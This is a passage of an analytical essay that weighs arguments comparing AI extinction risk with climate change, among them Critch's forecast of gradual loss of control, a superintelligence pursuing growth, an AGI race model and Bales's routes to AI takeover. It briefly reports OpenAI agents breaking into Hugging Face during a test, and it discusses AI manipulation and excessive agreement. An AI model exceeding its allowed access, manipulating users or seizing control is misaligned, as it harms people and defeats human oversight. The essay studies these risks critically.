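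Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but argues that today's world is far more tightly connected, so a crisis in one region can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. This is a good reason to expect wider crises than in the past. But world output was back above its pre-pandemic level by 2021, and the vaccines reached people through the same trade and transport links that had spread the virus.

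*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out resistance. Its examples of resistance are the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. The objection is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes society's ability to correct itself as shrinking rather than absent. The Luddites are also a weak example of successful resistance, because the machines remained in use.

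Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to build and test models of this feedback. The paper also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the harms build up to a catastrophe that need not be existential. Cascades and thresholds support that version much better.

### Critch's 50 per cent

Critch puts the chance that everyone will be dead by 2050 at about 85 per cent. He attributes 35 percentage points to humanity losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. The other 50 come from a slower process in which humanity survives the arrival of AGI but gradually cedes control of the Earth to it, then dies out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. Critch expects this to happen mostly in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

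To avoid double counting, Critch assigns any extinction that begins with a loss of control to the first figure, even if pollution is the direct cause. The second figure covers only the 65 per cent of futures in which humanity survives the first danger. Critch expects extinction in 50 of those 65, or about 77 per cent. In Sienicki and Sienicki's notation, P(F) × (1 − Q) is about 0.77, so neither factor can be below that. Critch therefore has to believe both that people will very probably cede control and that extinction will very probably follow if they do.

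Climate change supports only part of this:

| Claim in Critch's forecast | What climate change contributes |
|---|---|
| Automated industries come to sustain one another without people | Nothing |
| Some people accept that machines will replace humanity | Nothing |
| Everyone else fails to stop the process | Some support, from decades of slow progress |
| Pollution, depletion or conflict kills everyone | A case of industry damaging habitability, but not of extinction |

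The second claim matters a great deal to the forecast. Critch expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans. He calls their attitude "successionism", which means foreseeing that AI will lead to human extinction within their lifetimes and accepting it. Christiano asks why the owners of automated companies would let the companies destroy the air that the owners breathe, and one answer would be that some owners might not care much about their own survival. The deaths could still be a side effect, but one that somebody had foreseen and accepted. Oil companies have not usually thought about warming in that way.

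Critch estimates, from talking to hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps up to 10 per cent, would be okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. That is worrying, but people may say things in conversation that they would never act on. Developers also aren't typical of the voters, soldiers and shareholders who would have to go along with it. Most wealth and power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction if they saw it coming.

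Critch replies that the process would make the tolerant minority more powerful. Suppose successionists own 5 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30 per cent a year because they automate everything, while everyone else's grows by 10 per cent. They would own half of all wealth after about 18 years. To reach half in ten years, as Critch's timetable seems to require, their wealth would have to grow by about 48 per cent a year. Everyone else would also have to refrain from copying their methods, taxing them or banning what they do.

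In 2021 Critch gave a similar process at least a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction this century. Climate change probably doesn't explain any rise in the estimate since then, because the record of emissions has changed little. The 50 per cent figure depends mainly on Critch's views about AI and about people who would welcome being replaced.

Critch presents the forecast as something people should try to change. Critch suggests protecting industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare and farming, so that powerful companies keep a commercial interest in human survival. The economy would then still depend on people, at least as customers. But Critch accepts that these customers would need some income or political power of their own.

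### Training AI to pursue growth

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the economic system in which companies are building AI. They work in post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of ever-higher output. They suggest that AI could be a greater existential risk than climate change, so readers could easily take the paper to be arguing that environmental damage would lead to extinction.

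O'Neill and colleagues describe two separate routes to disaster. In the first, AI speeds up economic growth, and better efficiency doesn't save resources because companies respond by producing more. They say this could end in "ecological collapse", but not that everyone would die. In the second, people train a superintelligent AI to pursue endless growth, and it treats humans as resources to exploit. The existential claim depends on this second route, which would be just as dangerous on a planet with a stable climate.

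The paper therefore doesn't infer extinction from pollution, but its second route also has a gap. A company that wants to grow doesn't necessarily build machines that pursue growth, because it may make more money by selling a system that does what its customers ask. O'Neill and colleagues' best support is that competition rewards speed and profit over safety. This could make developers less likely to notice that a system has acquired a bad goal, but it doesn't show that the goal would be growth.

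Their use of the climate record itself is more modest. They argue that people already have the technology to replace fossil fuels, so "the issue isn't knowledge, it's action". That is a little harsh, given how much the growth of emissions has slowed, but it supports their proposal to cap data centres' energy use. A cap would limit the damage even if more efficient AI led companies to use more AI.

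### "Real, but not existential"

The climate precedent can also make people too relaxed. In an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barak Gila, a former software engineer, argues that AI risk is "like climate change: real, but not existential". Gila accepts that AI agents won't be aligned with human wishes and that companies and armies will use them heavily.

The comparison with climate change supports the claim that people will survive AI no better than the claim that they won't. Fossil fuels are finite, and the companies that burn them need workers and customers, but an AI economy might have neither limit. To argue that people will survive AI because they would survive climate change, Gila would have to show that at least one of these limits would still apply, for example because machines will need human engineers for a very long time. Vermeer's remark that people could move to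 the poles is more careful, because it concerns only ordinary climate change that AI has sped up.

Gila's other reasons for optimism don't depend on climate change. Gila says developers should keep a model off the internet while they test it, keep humans supervising it for years and withhold it from the public if it proves very dangerous. If an AI still takes over an organisation and starts breaking the law, the armed forces should destroy that organisation. These precautions are sensible but work only if people take them in time. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In the production web story, people consider force only after the factories are too well defended.

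Gila also advises anyone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2035 below 5 per cent to stop worrying until 2030, because some likelihoods "round to zero". But a 5 per cent chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, which is far too many to round to zero.

Another way to claim too little is to dismiss the precedent as mere rhetoric. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) complains that people consistently mistake analogies for arguments, and that many analogies give the impression of a specific and credible model of AI when no such model exists. This is a good objection to comparisons meant to describe what an AI system is like, such as calling it an alien mind.

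The climate comparison is mostly about how companies and governments behave, and many of the same ones would be involved with AI. Economists have models of how they act when each gains from causing damage that all of them share, and can test those models against decades of data. Climate change is therefore evidence about coordination. Barnett's complaint applies much better to claims about severity, because no model connects a few degrees of warming to what automated factories might do.

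*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* uses only the part of the comparison that works. It recommends building effective organisations and patiently developing relationships with people in power, as climate campaigners have done. It applies this advice to problems ranging from spam to extinction, but doesn't use climate change to judge how bad any of them would be.

### Is AI a harder problem than climate change?

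People have struggled for decades with climate change, even though it has been slow and scientists have measured and understood it well. That might suggest they will fail at a problem that is faster and less well understood. *Governing the unprecedented* describes free-riding, scientific uncertainty and political inertia as "resurfacing almost identically" in the debate about AI, but warns that AI could compress decades of risk into a few rounds of training. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, similarly suggests that people working on AI safety may have less time to learn.

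*Why AGI is not like climate change* gives a further reason for pessimism. It describes a game in which two rivals can either hold back or race to build AGI (A's payoff comes first):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome where both race is also the worst one for the rest of humanity. Two rivals can sometimes escape such a dilemma if they expect to face each other for many years. Suppose that if A races this year, B will race every year afterwards. A then gets 4 once and 2 from then on, instead of 3 every year. If *δ* is the value A puts on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now, holding back is at least as good when

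3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which is true whenever *δ* is at least 0.5. But if the first to build AGI could dominate permanently, A would get 4 every year by racing ahead alone. That is worth 4/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 3/(1 − *δ*) however much A cares about the future. The essay concludes that, unlike in fisheries or climate policy, a longer view doesn't weaken the temptation.

The argument holds only if the prize is as absolute as the racers believe. If B could see A pulling ahead and had time to catch up or retaliate, patience would help again. The prize would also be worthless if the winner's own AI killed the winner.

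Pessimists who cite climate change tend to leave out an important respect in which AI looks like the easier problem. Frontier AI has few developers, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels, and replacing those fuels means rebuilding the whole energy system. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that most advanced models come from a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China. The number of countries matters in Barrett's example, where two could hold each other to an agreement by threatening to abandon it, but 200 could not.

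However, a small number of developers helps with only one of the two problems that people would face:

| | Climate change | Slowing frontier AI | Limiting damage from an AI economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Nearly every country and industry | A few companies and governments | Possibly thousands of AI-run companies, or whoever can still control them |
| How fast it moves | Over decades | Over months or years | Unknown |
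| How easy it is to measure | Easy | Hard | Easy for land and air, harder for loss of control |
| What restraint costs | Replacing most of the energy supply | Perhaps losing a race | Lower output |

The advantage of having few developers may be temporary. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and the developer can't take it back. By the time thousands of companies ran on AI, limiting their pollution would be a problem much more like climate change.

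Neither problem is easier in every respect that matters, so we can't predict failure on AI from failure on climate change, or success on AI from its small number of developers. The climate record does support the weaker conclusion that we shouldn't count on warnings and measurements alone to stop damage from AI, since decades of warnings and good measurements did not stop emissions from rising.

### More careful claims

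Bales argues that AI could cause a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. The argument has three parts: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. Bales defends each part separately and concludes only that they are plausible enough to deserve study. Bales points out that NASA's engineers also study how a mission could fail without having to prove that it will.

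Bales explains the interaction between harms more concretely than Kasirzadeh does. Some harms make society worse at dealing with others, as Covid-19 did when it left Britain's health services with little spare capacity. Rich people can also shelter from many harms, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.

Bales describes three routes from these harms to an existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of control to AI systems, and a deliberate takeover by AI. The first two could leave most people alive. Naming the routes is more useful than appealing to a threshold, because readers can judge how likely each route is.

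A chain of plausible claims can still be improbable. If each of Bales's three claims had a 30 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be less than 3 per cent. Bales also concentrates on interactions that make things worse, and mentions only in passing that a dramatic accident could lead to better regulation. That focus is reasonable in a study of what could go wrong, but anyone who treats the paper as a forecast claims more than Bales does.

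Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use a different precedent, social media, for a smaller claim. They worry that repeated conversations with AI could gradually harm people through excessive agreement, manipulation and loss of privacy, even if each reply seems acceptable. Researchers have measured similar processes on social media. For instance, people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. Among adolescents, the link between social media use and wellbeing was positive for some, negative for others and weak or absent for the rest.

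Li and colleagues use these findings to decide what to measure in AI, but don't assume that AI has the same effects. They also report a four-week trial that doesn't fit their worry neatly. The type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but their problems might have led them to use it more. Li and colleagues want gradual harms to get sustained attention alongside existential threats, but don't claim that the two are equally severe. The harms they predict are about as large as those in their precedent, so they don't need to justify predicting extinction from a case of moderate damage.

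Sienicki and Sienicki are similarly cautious and give no probability of extinction. Their equation describes how several dangers could together cause a steep rise in harm, but they point out that nobody has fitted it to data. They also argue that past disasters show neither that people will always recover nor that a permanent loss is inevitable, which counts against both Gila's inference and Kasirzadeh's.

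They also warn against judging safety by the share of catastrophes that people survive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain an AI catastrophe, and 10 of those 100 end in extinction. A safety measure that prevents 80 of the 90 survivable catastrophes and 5 of the 10 extinctions leaves 15 catastrophes, 5 of which end in extinction. The share that people survive falls from 90 to 67 per cent, even though extinction is half as likely.

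A danger that nobody has thought of yet can't meet the demand for separate support at every step, because meeting it requires describing a route to extinction in detail. An argument for extinction that fails this test is incomplete, but its failure doesn't show that extinction is unlikely.
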